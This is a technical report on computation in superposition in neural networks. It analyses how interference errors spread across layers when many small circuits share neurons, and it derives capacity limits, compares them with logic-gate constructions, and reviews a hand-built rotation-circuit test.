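The number of copies, S, does not affect the mean squared overlap, because S cancels out. With more copies, circuits share neurons more often, but each shared neuron causes less interference. A larger S does reduce the worst-case noise, which occurs when an inactive circuit shares a neuron with each of the z active ones. The noise can then reach z/S times a typical circuit's activation. For an active circuit the limit is (z − 1)/S, because only the other z − 1 active circuits can interfere with it.

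With one copy per neuron, a single active neighbour would be enough to give an inactive circuit a full-strength signal. With seven copies and three active circuits, the leak can still reach 43 per cent of full strength (own arithmetic). Inactive circuits must suppress noise of this size, so S should be large compared with z.

A limit on S follows from counting pairs of neurons. A pool of D/d neurons contains (D/d)(D/d − 1)/2 pairs, and a circuit with S neurons in the pool uses S(S − 1)/2 of them. No two circuits may use the same pair, because they would then share two neurons. The pairs used by all T circuits must therefore fit into the total, which requires

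S(S − 1) ≤ (D/d)(D/d − 1)/T.

Linsefors reports that she first got this bound and its proof from ChatGPT. The proof does not show how to find sets that reach the limit, and the spacing procedure falls well short of it. In the example, the limit is 16 copies, but the procedure allows only seven. It finds about 31,300 sets of seven neurons, which is enough for the 25,000 circuits, but only about 23,100 sets of eight (own arithmetic). For a pool of 250 neurons and S = 6, *Rotations in Superposition* gives the procedure's maximum as 557 circuits, while the pair count would permit 2,075 (own arithmetic).

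A small change to the procedure would produce more sets, allowing more circuits or more copies, but it would load some neurons more heavily than others. Linsefors and Bushnaq judged that the gain in S was probably not worth the larger errors. Doubling the network's width to 20,000 while keeping the same 25,000 circuits raises the theoretical maximum from 16 copies to 32 (own arithmetic).

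## How interference spreads from layer to layer

In the corrected construction, the large network holds each circuit's values as averages over shared neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq define the error of circuit t in layer l as the difference between the value read from those neurons and the value the circuit would have computed on its own:

εₜˡ = Uₜˡ Aˡ − aₜˡ.

The packing works as long as this error stays well below the size of the signal. The numbers below are for a signal of size 1 and the same example as before, with seven copies of every circuit neuron and one active circuit.

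### Splitting the error

On any given input, a ReLU neuron is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. Linsefors and Bushnaq represent this with a diagonal matrix Rˡ, which has a 1 for every neuron in the layer that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. A second matrix, Rₜˡ, shows which neurons would be on if circuit t were alone in the network. With these two matrices, the error splits exactly into three parts.

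| Part of the error | Formula |
|---|---|
| Embedding overlap error | Uₜˡ Rˡ Σ Eᵤˡ wᵤˡ aᵤˡ⁻¹, summed over all circuits u except t |
| Propagation error | Uₜˡ Rˡ Σ Eᵤˡ wᵤˡ εᵤˡ⁻¹, summed over all circuits u |
| ReLU activation error | Uₜˡ (Rˡ − Rₜˡ) Eₜˡ wₜˡ aₜˡ⁻¹ |

The embedding overlap error consists of other circuits' correct signals, which circuit t picks up because it shares neurons with them. The propagation error consists of errors from the previous layer, which the weights of every circuit carry forward. The ReLU activation error arises when interference switches on a neuron of circuit t that should be off, or switches off one that should be on.

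The ReLU activation error is negligible. For an inactive circuit it is exactly zero, because aₜˡ⁻¹ is zero. For an active circuit, interference can wrongly turn a neuron on or off, but the resulting error is never larger than the interference, because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. If a neuron should receive −0.05 and output 0, but interference adds 0.08, it outputs 0.03, an error of 0.03. If it should receive 0.05 and interference subtracts 0.08, it outputs 0, an error of 0.05. The estimates of the other two parts already count the interference at full size on every neuron that an active circuit uses, as if all those neurons were on, so they cover this error and sometimes overstate it.

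### From active circuits to inactive ones

Only the z active circuits contribute to the embedding overlap error, because inactive circuits have no signal of their own. The mean squared overlap between two circuits is d/D, and the squares of unrelated signals add, so an inactive circuit has a typical overlap error of √(zd/D). For an active circuit, it is √((z − 1)d/D), because only the other z − 1 active circuits interfere with it. In the example, the error is 0.02 for inactive circuits and zero for the active one.

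The figure of 0.02 is an average over all the inactive circuits. The active circuit's 483 neighbours each read 0.14 of its signal, and the rest read exactly zero. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives an example of a more misleading average: a layer that computes many logic gates can have an expected share of wrong gates below 10⁻²¹ and still make a mistake on most inputs.

The same leak appears in the 50-neuron network trained in *Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is Likely Computation in Superposition*, which computes the ReLU of 100 features, each present 2 per cent of the time. When one feature is present, its output is only about 0.81 of the correct value, and the shortfall is almost identical for all 100 features. The paper attributes this to leakage through shared neurons. Shrinking every output also shrinks the leak into the many absent features, which lowers the training loss, the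 fourth power of the error, overall. The network has only one hidden layer, so the leak cannot spread to later ones.

### Back into the active circuits

In the packed network, the embedding overlap error is the only error in layer 1, because the designer supplies the circuits' inputs exactly. The propagation error first appears in layer 2 and is the largest error from then on.

The 483 neighbours each enter layer 2 with a false input, a seventh of the active circuit's vector. Their weights multiply it like a real input and write the results to the neighbours' own neurons in layer 2. Because neurons are randomly reassigned between layers, only about nine of these neighbours still share neurons with the active circuit. The active circuit reads a seventh of what each of the nine writes, so each returns 1/49 of the original signal, changed by its own weights. Nine contributions with unrelated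 signs add up to about three times the size of one, or about 0.06 of the original signal (own arithmetic).

With only one active circuit, all of this noise is therefore its own signal, returned through other circuits' weights. The formulas for the packing show the path directly. Before the ReLU, the layer maps the active circuit's old values to its new ones by the matrix

Uₜˡ Wˡ Eₜˡ⁻¹ = wₜˡ + (1/S²) Σ wᵤˡ,

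where the sum covers the circuits u that share neurons with t in both layers (own derivation). In the example, the circuit runs on its own weights plus 1/49 of the weights of about nine others. What the calculation treats as noise is in this case a fixed distortion of the circuit's weight matrix, the same on every input that activates only that circuit. With several active circuits, each also receives the others' signals in this way.

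Anthropic's interpretability researchers describe the same effect in the Transformer Circuits Thread. When the features in two layers are in superposition, the weights between them must be too. Even someone who has found all the right features will then see many connections between them that exist only because the features overlap. The researchers call these connections interference weights. These weights affect what the model computes, but they do nothing useful and may make its performance worse. The researchers mention a hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer.

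Because inactive circuits leave their weights in the large network, any of the 25,000 can take in a leak and pass it on. This is why the propagation error depends on all T circuits, although only z are active. An active circuit reads from T others with a mean squared overlap of d/D each. If each of them has a typical error of √(zd/D), the error that enters the active circuit is

√(Td/D) · √(zd/D) = √(zTd²/D²).

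Counting the circuits that share neurons gives the same result. The active circuits disturb about zS²Td/D other circuits, and a fraction S²d/D of those share neurons with a given active circuit in the next layer. Each one that does returns 1/S² of the signal to that circuit. Multiplying the square root of the number of contributions by the size of each gives √(zTd²/D²), because S cancels out (own derivation).

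Both calculations assume that the contributions have unrelated signs. If all nine pushed the active circuit in the same direction, the error would be 0.19 instead of 0.06. Without the random reassignment of neurons, it would be about 0.45 even with unrelated signs (own arithmetic). *Rotations in Superposition* handles similar circuits by splitting each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits and a remainder. It embeds the remainders as before. For the shared average, it adds a small negative constant between neurons that no circuit connects, so that the average leak between different circuits is zero.

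### How the errors add up over layers

An inactive circuit can receive noise from three sources in the previous layer. The active circuits' correct signals give it the overlap error √(zd/D), as in layer 1. The active circuits' errors reach it through the same small overlap, so an error of 0.1 in an active circuit adds only about 0.002. Noise from other inactive circuits reaches it only through neurons that an active circuit has switched on. In the example, the last two sources together raise the inactive error by only about 2 per cent by layer 5 (own arithmetic), so it stays close to √(zd/D) in every layer.

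An active circuit must keep its neurons on to pass its signal, so it also keeps the noise it has already received. If the circuit doesn't amplify that noise, the squared errors follow the rule

(active error in layer l)² ≈ (active error in layer l − 1)² + (Td/D)(zd/D).

The active error in layer 1 is small, or zero if only one circuit is active. Each later layer adds the same amount to the square, so from layer 2 onward

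active error ≈ √((l − 1)zTd²/D²).

The error grows with the square root of depth because each layer adds noise unrelated to the noise from earlier layers. If the noise from every layer added up in the same direction, the error would grow in proportion to depth.

This leaves out the direct leak between active circuits, which adds (z − 1)d/D to the squared error in every layer. *Rotations in Superposition* includes the leak because it was large enough to matter in the test. In the example with three active circuits, the leak raises the error at layer 5 only from about 0.22 to 0.23. It matters less as the network holds more circuits, because only the returning noise grows with T.

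Without noise suppression, every neuron would pass its noise on. In every layer, each circuit would pick up errors from all T others, whether or not they were active. The typical error would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, which is √10, or about 3.2, in the example. The table compares the two cases, using values calculated for this report from the formulas with all constants set to 1.

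| Layer | Inactive circuits, noise suppressed | Active circuit, noise suppressed | Typical circuit, no suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 2.0 |

At layer 2, suppression affects only the inactive circuits, because the active circuit receives noise through neurons that are open with or without suppression. When suppression is used, the inactive circuits start each layer with only a fresh leak of 0.02. Without it, they enter layer 3 with an error of 0.06, and by layer 5 the error is twice the size of the signal.

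The factor √(Td/D) exceeds 1 whenever the network holds more circuits than would fit on dedicated neurons. In any such network, unsuppressed noise will exceed the signal if there are enough layers, but this takes more layers when there are fewer circuits. With 5,000 circuits, twice the baseline, the factor would be about 1.4, and the error would first exceed the signal at layer 13 (own arithmetic).

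### Suppressing noise with flat activation functions

A ReLU is flat below zero, so it removes small amounts of noise there, but above zero it passes noise through at full size. The construction uses the flat part to block noise at every neuron that serves only inactive circuits. In the example, the active circuit uses 28 neurons in a layer, and the other 9,972 should stay off. The disturbed circuits write noise to neurons throughout the layer, but only about 0.3 per cent of it lands on the active circuit's 28 neurons and survives (own arithmetic). The same layer therefore performs the computation and removes noise, whereas Hänni and colleagues need separate correction layers, each of which divides the interference by a factor that grows as a power of log m, for m features. Their correction works only if the interference is small to begin with and m is at most D^1.5, up to logarithmic factors.

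The circuits' negative bias also allows their noise to cancel, because disturbed circuits can then write both positive and negative numbers, provided the sum stays below the threshold. Without the bias, they could write only zeros and negative numbers, which would add up and push the active circuit downward. A closed neuron in the example serves about 70 circuits, of which one or two on average are disturbed (own arithmetic). A few neurons will serve more. If their combined noise crosses the threshold, these neurons switch on and pass the noise to the next layer, where it may switch on others. The error formulas then no longer hold, and errors in the hand-built test with rotation circuits grow faster than predicted.

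This scheme seems to imply that very few neurons are active at once, and real networks do not look like that. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, about 20 per cent of MLP neurons are active at a time, compared with at most 0.28 per cent in the example. Linsefors and Bushnaq regard the low rate as an artefact of using single ReLUs. Two ReLUs can be combined into

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

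which is flat on both sides. Below 0 both neurons are off, and above 1 both are on and their changes cancel. An input of 1.3 with noise of 0.1 still gives exactly 1. A network could therefore suppress noise while many of its neurons are active. Both neurons must receive the same noise, however, so circuits would have to share such pairs as units.

10,000 neurons make only 5,000 pairs. If each circuit in the example still needed four units, now four pairs, the error at layer 2 would double to 0.13. If two pairs were enough, it would stay at 0.06 (own arithmetic). Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest that some circuits might be narrower when built from pairs, and that a network could mix different combinations of neurons in one layer.

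*Rotations in Superposition* uses a pair of this kind to maintain an On-indicator, a value inside each circuit that is 1 when the circuit is active and 0 when it is not. A single ReLU could update the On-indicator α as ReLU(2α − 1). This removes small errors around 0 but doubles errors just below 1, so that an indicator of 0.99 falls to 0.68 after five layers (own arithmetic). The pair

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

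gives 0 for any α below 0.25 and 1 for any α above 0.75, which removes moderate errors on both sides. Between these thresholds, it doubles errors as well. Like the rounding in the AND construction, this works because the only correct values are 0 and 1.

Some evidence suggests that language models suppress small disturbances. Heimersheim and Mendel (2023) slightly altered the activations of GPT-2 small and found plateaus, regions in which the output hardly changed. Hänni and colleagues cite this study as weak evidence for error correction. The plateaus show that small disturbances fade, but those disturbances may not resemble the interference between circuits. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) also altered activations, and their study provides more specific evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports that they found signs of error correction specific to individual features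 in large language models.

### Why circuits may need to use few neurons

Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively predict that each circuit in a network that computes in superposition uses only a small share of the neurons. A neuron must be open to carry an active circuit's signal, and an open neuron also lets noise through. If the active circuits kept most of a layer's neurons open, few closed neurons would be left to stop noise from passing between inactive circuits. With paired ReLUs, a pair counts as open when it is on its sloped part.

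The more circuits the network holds, the smaller the share of open neurons must be. Suppose the active circuits hold open a fraction q of the neurons. Noise passing from one inactive circuit to another is then multiplied by about √(qTd/D) per layer, instead of √(Td/D), and dies out only if q is smaller than D/(Td). With ten times as many circuits as the baseline, as in the example, at most a tenth of the neurons can be open, and the construction uses far fewer. With twice the baseline, up to half could be open (own derivation). Heavily packed networks therefore need sparse neuron use to suppress this noise, but the limit is much looser for networks that hold only slightly more circuits than the baseline.

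Several single-layer networks compute with dense connections, so every neuron takes part in every result. *Compressed Computation* found that training on the AND task produces a dense network, whereas the constructions in the theory are sparse. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights contains the AND of every pair of its inputs. One reads off the AND of one pair by adding the outputs of the neurons whose weights from the two inputs have the same sign and subtracting the rest. The errors largely cancel, leaving a total error of about 1/√D, up to logarithmic factors.

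These cases show that computing many results with few neurons does not by itself require sparse connections. *The Ball and the Box* also cautions that trained networks need not use the mechanism in the theoretical constructions, and that several mechanisms could explain a layer with far fewer neurons than features. But a single layer can tolerate dense connections because no later layer feeds its noise back into the results. For the same reason, the sparse connections in the network trained on the fourth power of the error do not confirm the prediction. A proper test needs either at least two layers of shared neurons or inputs with added noise to imitate an earlier layer, which Linsefors tried in some preliminary training runs.

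The argument also covers only plain MLPs. Transformers contain other operations that might reduce noise, such as layer norm, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size, and softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Softmax could give a small unwanted score almost no weight when another score is much larger. Linsefors and Bushnaq have not investigated either operation. Linsefors still expects networks that compute in superposition to use few neurons per circuit to some extent, even if they can also suppress noise in other ways, because this is an easy way to reduce it.

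## How many circuits fit as more become active

A packing can hold more circuits until the errors stop them from working. In the corrected construction, an active circuit's typical error from layer 2 onward is about √((l − 1)zTd²/D²). Leaving depth aside, this stays small compared with the signal as long as

T ≪ D²/(zd²),

where ≪ means "much smaller than". If z stays fixed, a network twice as wide has room for four times as many circuits, while dedicated neurons would hold only twice as many. Doubling the number of active circuits halves the capacity.

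At the limit, the error is as large as the signal. Limiting the error to a tenth of the signal divides the capacity by a hundred, as in the 2024 construction, and depth reduces it further. In the example network, D²/d² is 6.25 million. With five layers and a tolerance of a tenth, about 15,600 circuits fit if one is active at a time, compared with 2,500 on dedicated neurons. With three active, about 3,100 fit. With four, fewer fit than on dedicated neurons, partly because active circuits also leak directly into one another (own arithmetic).

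According to a comment beneath *Rotations in Superposition*, the hand-built test works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. The limit is then 25,000 circuits for the example network and 250 for a network a tenth as wide, which could fit the same number by giving each circuit its own neurons (own arithmetic).

### Errors on the worst input

Even if the typical error is small, some circuits may fail on some inputs. Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore also estimate the largest error that any active circuit has on any input. They treat the errors as random draws from a normal distribution. The largest of n such draws is about √(2 log n) times the typical one. Here n is the number of ways to choose z active circuits out of T, multiplied by z because each choice gives one error per active circuit. The logarithm of n is roughly z log T, so the largest squared error is about z log T times the typical squared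 error. This adds a second factor of z to the limit:

T ≪ D²/(z²d²), up to logarithmic factors.

In the example with 25,000 circuits and one active, the worst error is about 4.5 times the typical one, or 0.57 of the signal at layer 5. With three active, it is about 7.7 times the typical one, or 1.7 times the signal. If the worst error with one circuit active had to stay at a tenth of the signal, the five-layer network could hold only about 1,100 circuits, fewer than half as many as dedicated neurons would allow. A network ten times as wide could hold about 70,000, nearly three times as many as dedicated neurons would allow at that width (own arithmetic).

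Linsefors and Bushnaq think the normal distribution is a fair approximation because each error is the sum of many unrelated contributions from inactive circuits. But in the example, a single active circuit gets back only about nine such contributions in each layer. A normal distribution can fit the middle of such a sum's distribution well but the extremes badly, and the worst-case estimate depends on the extremes.

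The draws are also not independent, as Linsefors and Bushnaq acknowledge, because the circuits' positions in the network are fixed. They argue that errors on different inputs have little in common if z is much smaller than T. This is doubtful for inputs that share active circuits. At layer 2, the error in an active circuit is approximately a sum of z terms, one for each active circuit. Each term depends only on the two circuits involved and their values. The example has about 2.6 trillion sets of three circuits, but all their errors are built from the same 625 million terms (own derivation).

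The factor z² still holds despite this objection. On a typical input the z terms have unrelated signs, so their sum grows with √z. But on some inputs, a circuit will be active together with the circuits that disturb it most, and they will all disturb it in the same direction. The terms then add up in proportion to z, and the squared error grows in proportion to z² (own derivation).

The limit on copies gives the same result without assuming a normal distribution. The leak into an inactive circuit can reach z/S, where S is the number of copies of each circuit neuron. If the circuit can suppress noise up to a level τ, S must be at least z/τ. But the pair count limits S to about D/(d√T), so T can be at most about τ²D²/(z²d²) (own derivation).

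All these arguments assume that any z circuits can be active together. If certain circuits are never active together in the data, a designer could let them interfere more strongly and fit more circuits into the network.

### Circuits with a fixed chance of being active

The limits so far treat z as fixed while T grows, so each circuit must become rarer as the network holds more of them. Suppose instead that every circuit is active with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then z is pT on average, and adding circuits also raises the number active at once. Substituting pT for z gives

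T ≪ (D/d)/√p for the typical error, and

T ≪ ((D/d)/p)^(2/3) for the worst error.

The table gives both limits for D/d = 2,500, without constants, logarithms or the effect of depth (own derivation and arithmetic throughout).

| Probability p | Typical-error limit on T | Active circuits there | Worst-case limit on T | Active circuits there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7,900 | 790 | 850 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 25,000 | 250 | 4,000 | 40 |
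| 0.001 | 79,000 | 79 | 18,000 | 18 |
| 0.0001 | 250,000 | 25 | 85,000 | 9 |

The first row already strains the construction, which requires z to be much smaller than D/d.

If each circuit is active a fixed fraction p of the time, the typical-error limit is 1/√p times the dedicated-neuron baseline at every width. For circuits active 1 per cent of the time, the gain is at most a factor of ten. The quadratic growth with width therefore depends on each circuit being active less often as the number of circuits grows. That may be reasonable if a wider network adds increasingly specialised circuits, but not if it adds more circuits of the same kind.

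The worst-case limit is less favourable because, for fixed p, it grows with the 2/3 power of the width, more slowly than the baseline of dedicated neurons. For p = 0.01, the two are equal when D/d is 10,000. In a wider network, fewer circuits would fit with a guarantee for every input than with dedicated neurons.

The gain shrinks further because circuits can tolerate only limited noise. If they tolerate a typical error of ε, as a fraction of the signal, the typical-error limit falls to ε(D/d)/√p, so superposition fits more circuits than dedicated neurons would only when p is below about ε². If ε is 0.1, this threshold is about 1 per cent. Accounting for five layers and the direct leak between active circuits lowers it to about 0.1 per cent.

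### Storing and computing

Far more circuits fit if the network only has to store their values. For storage, Linsefors and Bushnaq give a capacity of about

(1/d) · e^(D/(8zd)),

which grows exponentially with D. With z circuits active, zd numbers are present, and each reading picks up noise of about √(zd/D). The chance that normally distributed noise of this size exceeds one half is roughly e^(−D/(8zd)). About e^(D/(8zd)) numbers can therefore be read before one reading is likely to be that far off, and each circuit needs d readings (own derivation).

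For the example network with one active circuit, the formula gives about 10^135 circuits, compared with 6.25 million for computation, even ignoring all constants. But the formula's standard is weaker than that of the worst-case limit for computing, because it requires correct readings on one typical input instead of on every combination of active circuits. A similar calculation for every combination has z² in place of z in the exponent (own derivation). This agrees with Shi and colleagues, who report that a linear map that recovers every combination of present features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number present.

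Storage capacity also grows exponentially only if few circuits are active. With 250 active, as in the second row of the table, the exponent is 1.25 and the formula gives less than one circuit. If p is fixed, storage capacity grows in proportion to (D/d)/p, apart from a logarithm, while computing capacity grows in proportion to (D/d)/√p. The gap between them shrinks from exponential to a factor of about 1/√p (own derivation).

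### The limit set by the number of weights

Storage needs far fewer resources because the network's weights do not have to specify the circuits. A layer of the large network has D² weights and a layer of a circuit has d², so at similar precision a network can run at most about D²/d² unrelated circuits.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a general version of this counting argument. They consider a fixed architecture that can compute any function in some family, depending on its parameters. A sender could transmit a message by choosing a function from the family and sending the corresponding parameters, and the receiver could identify the function by running the network on all inputs. If the family contains F functions, the parameters for almost all of them must therefore have at least log₂ F bits. The proof holds for any activation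 functions and connections, and the architecture need not be a neural network.

If the family consists of all choices of T circuits with n weights of b bits each, the large network needs about Tnb bits (own application of the theorem). What matters is therefore the number of bits, and a count of parameters is only a convenient substitute for it. Several things can change how the two compare:

- If circuits have weights in common or are variations on a pattern, a joint description can be much shorter than the sum of their separate descriptions. *Circuits in Superposition* states the limit as that sum, which is correct only for unrelated circuits.
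- A circuit that still works with its weights rounded to 4 bits needs only a quarter as much information as one with 16-bit weights. Weights in the large network that are more precise than those in the circuits could in principle specify more than one circuit weight each.
- Some circuit weights are redundant. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving all those out of it changes nothing, so about one weight per neuron carries no information. That is a quarter of the weights in the four-neuron circuits of the example (own arithmetic).
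- The map that writes the circuits' inputs into the large network can also hold information. In the corrected construction it already contains the circuits' first-layer weights, and in the example it has a billion entries, ten times as many as a layer of the large network (own arithmetic).

The counting limit does not depend on the number of active circuits, z, because the weights must specify every circuit, active or not. With one active circuit, the construction reaches this limit up to constants, logarithms and the noise tolerance. With more, it falls short by a factor of z for typical errors and z² for worst-case errors. The 2024 construction also fell short by a factor of z. Bushnaq and Mendel expected all constructions to have roughly the same limits in very wide networks, but they did not prove that the factor of z is unavoidable.

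A better choice of shared neurons would not close the gap, because it could reduce the mean squared leak between features by at most about 9 per cent. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, the square of the Welch bound is also a lower limit on this leak for any linear map that returns each feature at full strength. For the 100,000 circuit neurons in the example, the limit is 0.000090, and the corrected construction has about 0.000099 (own arithmetic). Removing the dependence on z would require something else, such as reading the shared neurons nonlinearly or making the leaks cancel better than they do with unrelated signs.

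### Comparison with logic gates

Theorems about logic gates are more rigorous than the error estimates for circuits. Hänni and colleagues need a width of about m^(2/3) for m features, so a network of width D fits about D^1.5 logic gates per layer, again up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 neurons this is about a million gates. Unlike the circuits in a packing, the gates may feed into one another through many layers. The exponent of 1.5 is not a proven maximum, and Hänni and colleagues expect about D² features to be possible, which they describe as the information-theoretic limit. With at most s features present in each layer, their theorem requires a width of about m^(2/3)s² for m gates, so the number of gates that fit in a fixed width falls as 1/s³ (own arithmetic from their formula).

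Adler and Shavit come much closer to D². Their construction computes m ANDs of chosen input pairs with on the order of √m · log m neurons and a constant number of layers. The revised paper's abstract gives the smaller figure √(m log m), but the theorems prove √m · log m. The construction makes no errors as long as at most two inputs are 1, and copies can be chained to any depth. With natural logarithms and all constants set to 1, a network of 10,000 neurons could compute about 570,000 ANDs, or 57 per neuron, which is still far fewer than D² (own arithmetic).

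The main difference from the earlier AND construction is that Adler and Shavit mostly assign random sets of neurons to the outputs instead of the inputs. They route both inputs of an AND to the set for its output, where a bias of −1 and a ReLU leave a signal only if both inputs are 1. The network averages over the set, writes the result into a new random code for the next layer and removes the remaining noise by thresholding. This works well if every input is used in at most m^(1/4) of the m outputs, or about 32 for a million ANDs (own arithmetic). Inputs used more often would cause too much interference, so they treat them separately.

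The simplest version of their scheme only rearranges its inputs, and its noise per neuron is at most on the order of m(log m)²/D². As with packing circuits, the noise stays small only while the number of items is well below D².

Adler and Shavit's lower bound, on the order of m log m bits for a network that can produce any ordering of m ANDs, leaves little room for improvement. With a constant number of layers and of bits per weight, a network of width D can therefore compute at most on the order of D²/log D ANDs. A single matrix of 8-bit weights for 10,000 neurons could specify an ordering of about 34 million ANDs (own arithmetic). The bound applies even when only two inputs are 1, and even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction (less than half) of the inputs. But if the order of the outputs does not matter and some errors are allowed, Adler and Shavit prove only that the number of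 bits must grow in proportion to m.

Adler and Shavit's construction is much more sensitive to the number of active features than the other results. Allowing s inputs to be 1 multiplies the number of neurons by about s · 2^s · log m. For ten active inputs, this factor is more than 10,000 even without the logarithm, compared with 100 for the s² factor in the theorem of Hänni and colleagues. Adler and Shavit name this exponential growth as a limitation.

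The table compares the results, leaving out constants and logarithms. s is the number of active features, z is the number of active circuits, and the third column shows how capacity falls as more of them become active.

| Result | Capacity at width D | Divided by | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed circuits, typical error | D²/d² circuits | z | typical inputs |
| Packed circuits, worst error | D²/d² circuits | z² | every input, by an estimate |
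| Hänni and colleagues | D^1.5 gates per layer | s³ | all but a negligible fraction of inputs |
| Adler and Shavit, construction | D² ANDs | (s · 2^s)² | every input |
| Adler and Shavit, upper limit | D² ANDs | no dependence | networks that can produce every ordering |

The capacities for ANDs have no factor of d² because an AND takes far less information to specify than a circuit. Specifying an AND only requires identifying two inputs and a place for the output, which takes a number of bits proportional to log m. A circuit needs d² weights in every layer, so circuits twice as wide take up four times as much of the large network's capacity, even if the same number are active.

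## A hand-built test with rotation circuits

The capacity formulas describe very wide networks and leave out constant factors, so they are of little use for networks small enough to run easily. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Linsefors and Bushnaq tested the construction on such a network. They set the weights of an MLP by hand and measured how far each circuit's values were from the correct ones.

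The network had 1,000 neurons per layer, split into four pools of 250. It held 557 circuits of four neurons each, the most that the allocation procedure can place in those pools. Each circuit neuron had six copies, so each network neuron served about 13 circuits (own arithmetic). One to three circuits were active at a time.

Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own angle, which Linsefors and Bushnaq drew at random and kept the same in every layer. The network has six layers, counting the input, so an active vector goes through five rotations. They had no special reason for choosing rotations beyond wanting some simple circuits.

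### A rotation with an On-indicator

Linsefors and Bushnaq first tried plain rotations, which do not meet the construction's requirements. An inactive circuit has to turn small noise into zero, but a rotation preserves a vector's length. They therefore made each rotation depend on the circuit's On-indicator α (1 for active, 0 for inactive).

The vector has coordinates x₁ and x₂. Rotating it by the angle θ gives the coordinates x₁′ = x₁ cos θ − x₂ sin θ and x₂′ = x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ. The circuit's four neurons compute the following values.

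| Neuron | Computes | Value if active | Value if inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU(2α − 0.5) | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | ReLU(2α − 1.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | ReLU(x₁′ + 2α − 1) | x₁′ + 1 | 0 |
| 4 | ReLU(x₂′ + 2α − 1) | x₂′ + 1 | 0 |

The new On-indicator is the first neuron minus the second. Subtracting it from the third and fourth neurons gives the rotated vector.

For example, an active circuit that rotates the vector (0.6, 0.8) by 90 degrees should output (−0.8, 0.6). The third neuron receives −0.8 + 2 − 1 = 0.2, and subtracting the On-indicator of 1 gives −0.8. Active vectors have length 1, so no coordinate is below −1, and the added 1 keeps both neurons on. If the circuit is inactive, these neurons receive −1 plus any noise and stay off unless the noise exceeds 1.

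Neurons 1 and 2 together round the On-indicator, with thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75. The post's main text prints their two terms in the wrong order, which would turn an On-indicator of 1 into −1. The biases in its appendix, −0.5 for the first neuron and −1.5 for the second, give the right order.

Half of the circuit's neurons therefore only carry a constant value. Linsefors and Bushnaq admit that this looks a little silly, but they regard the On-indicator as a stand-in for more complicated logic that would decide which circuits run in each layer.

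### Changes to the embedding

The rotation circuits meet three of the four assumptions in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, but not the fourth, that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. All 557 circuits double their On-indicator and feed it to all four of their neurons, and only the rotation differs between circuits. When the weight matrices are averaged over random angles, the sines and cosines cancel, and every row of the average is (2, −2, 0, 0), which is the whole On-indicator mechanism without the rotation.

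With the original embedding, the shared part would probably have ruined the packing at layer 2. One active circuit shares neurons with about 74 others, and each of these reads a false On-indicator of 1/6. In the next layer, an average of 1.8 of these disturbed circuits use each neuron, and each circuit adds 2 × 1/6 = 1/3 to the neuron's input. These additions are all positive, so they total about 0.6 on a typical neuron. The first neuron of the step activates at 0.5, so the average neuron that should be off would switch on (own arithmetic).

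Embedding the shared average separately prevents this, using small negative weights between neurons that no circuit connects. In the test, those weights are about −0.06, compared with 1/6 for connections that some circuit uses (own arithmetic). An active circuit still receives its own On-indicator at full strength.

The circuits also have biases, which the original formulas left out. A large neuron has only one bias for all the circuits it is used for, so the circuits in a layer must have the same biases. The rotation circuits already do, and other circuits can be rescaled until their biases match, as long as the biases have the same sign. If the signs differ, the designer has to keep positive and negative biases in separate neurons, which can double d and cut the theoretical capacity D²/d² to a quarter (own arithmetic).

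Rotations also meet the requirement that active circuits must not amplify noise, because they change the direction of an error but not its length.

### Errors by layer and by number of active circuits

Linsefors and Bushnaq compared the errors with those from always guessing zero, which is the average of many random vectors of length 1. This guess is always off by exactly 1, so a circuit whose error reaches 1 does no better.

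With one active circuit, they ran the network 557 times, once for each circuit. With two or three, they ran it on 55,700 random pairs or triples. The table shows the results next to the squared errors that the theory predicts for an average active circuit. I calculated these predictions from the post's formula.

| Active circuits | Predicted squared error at layers 1, 3 and 5 | Rotations for which the average circuit beats guessing | Rotations for which every circuit does |
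|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.015, 0.031 | first 4 | first 2 |
| 2 | 0.033, 0.25, 0.47 | first 3 | first 1 |
| 3 | 0.067, 0.49, 0.91 | first 3 | none |

The predictions are all below 1, so the average circuit should have beaten the baseline through all five rotations. With one active circuit, the formula gives a squared error of about 0.03 at layer 5, or an error of about 0.17. The measured squared error was at least 1, more than thirty times the predicted value.

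The formula for active circuits is

squared error ≈ (l − 1)Tq²(z + 8(z − 1)) + 9lq(z − 1),

where l is the layer and q = d/D − 1/(ST) is the mean squared overlap between two circuits, here 0.0037. The first term is the noise that returns through inactive circuits, and the second is the direct leak between active ones. The numbers 8 and 9 come from the On-indicator. An active circuit adds 2 to each of its two vector neurons to keep them on, and the squared length of that addition is 2² + 2² = 8. The rotated vector adds another 1. A leak between two active circuits is therefore much stronger than the length of the vectors suggests.

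One term in the formula is a guess, because Linsefors and Bushnaq found no easy way to derive how the shared weights carry noise between active circuits. They assumed that this noise follows the same rule as the rest. When they checked the rule on invented values, it fitted well for small errors and few copies but was off by up to 50 per cent for larger ones. An error of that size is far too small to explain a factor of thirty, and the guessed term is zero when only one circuit is active.

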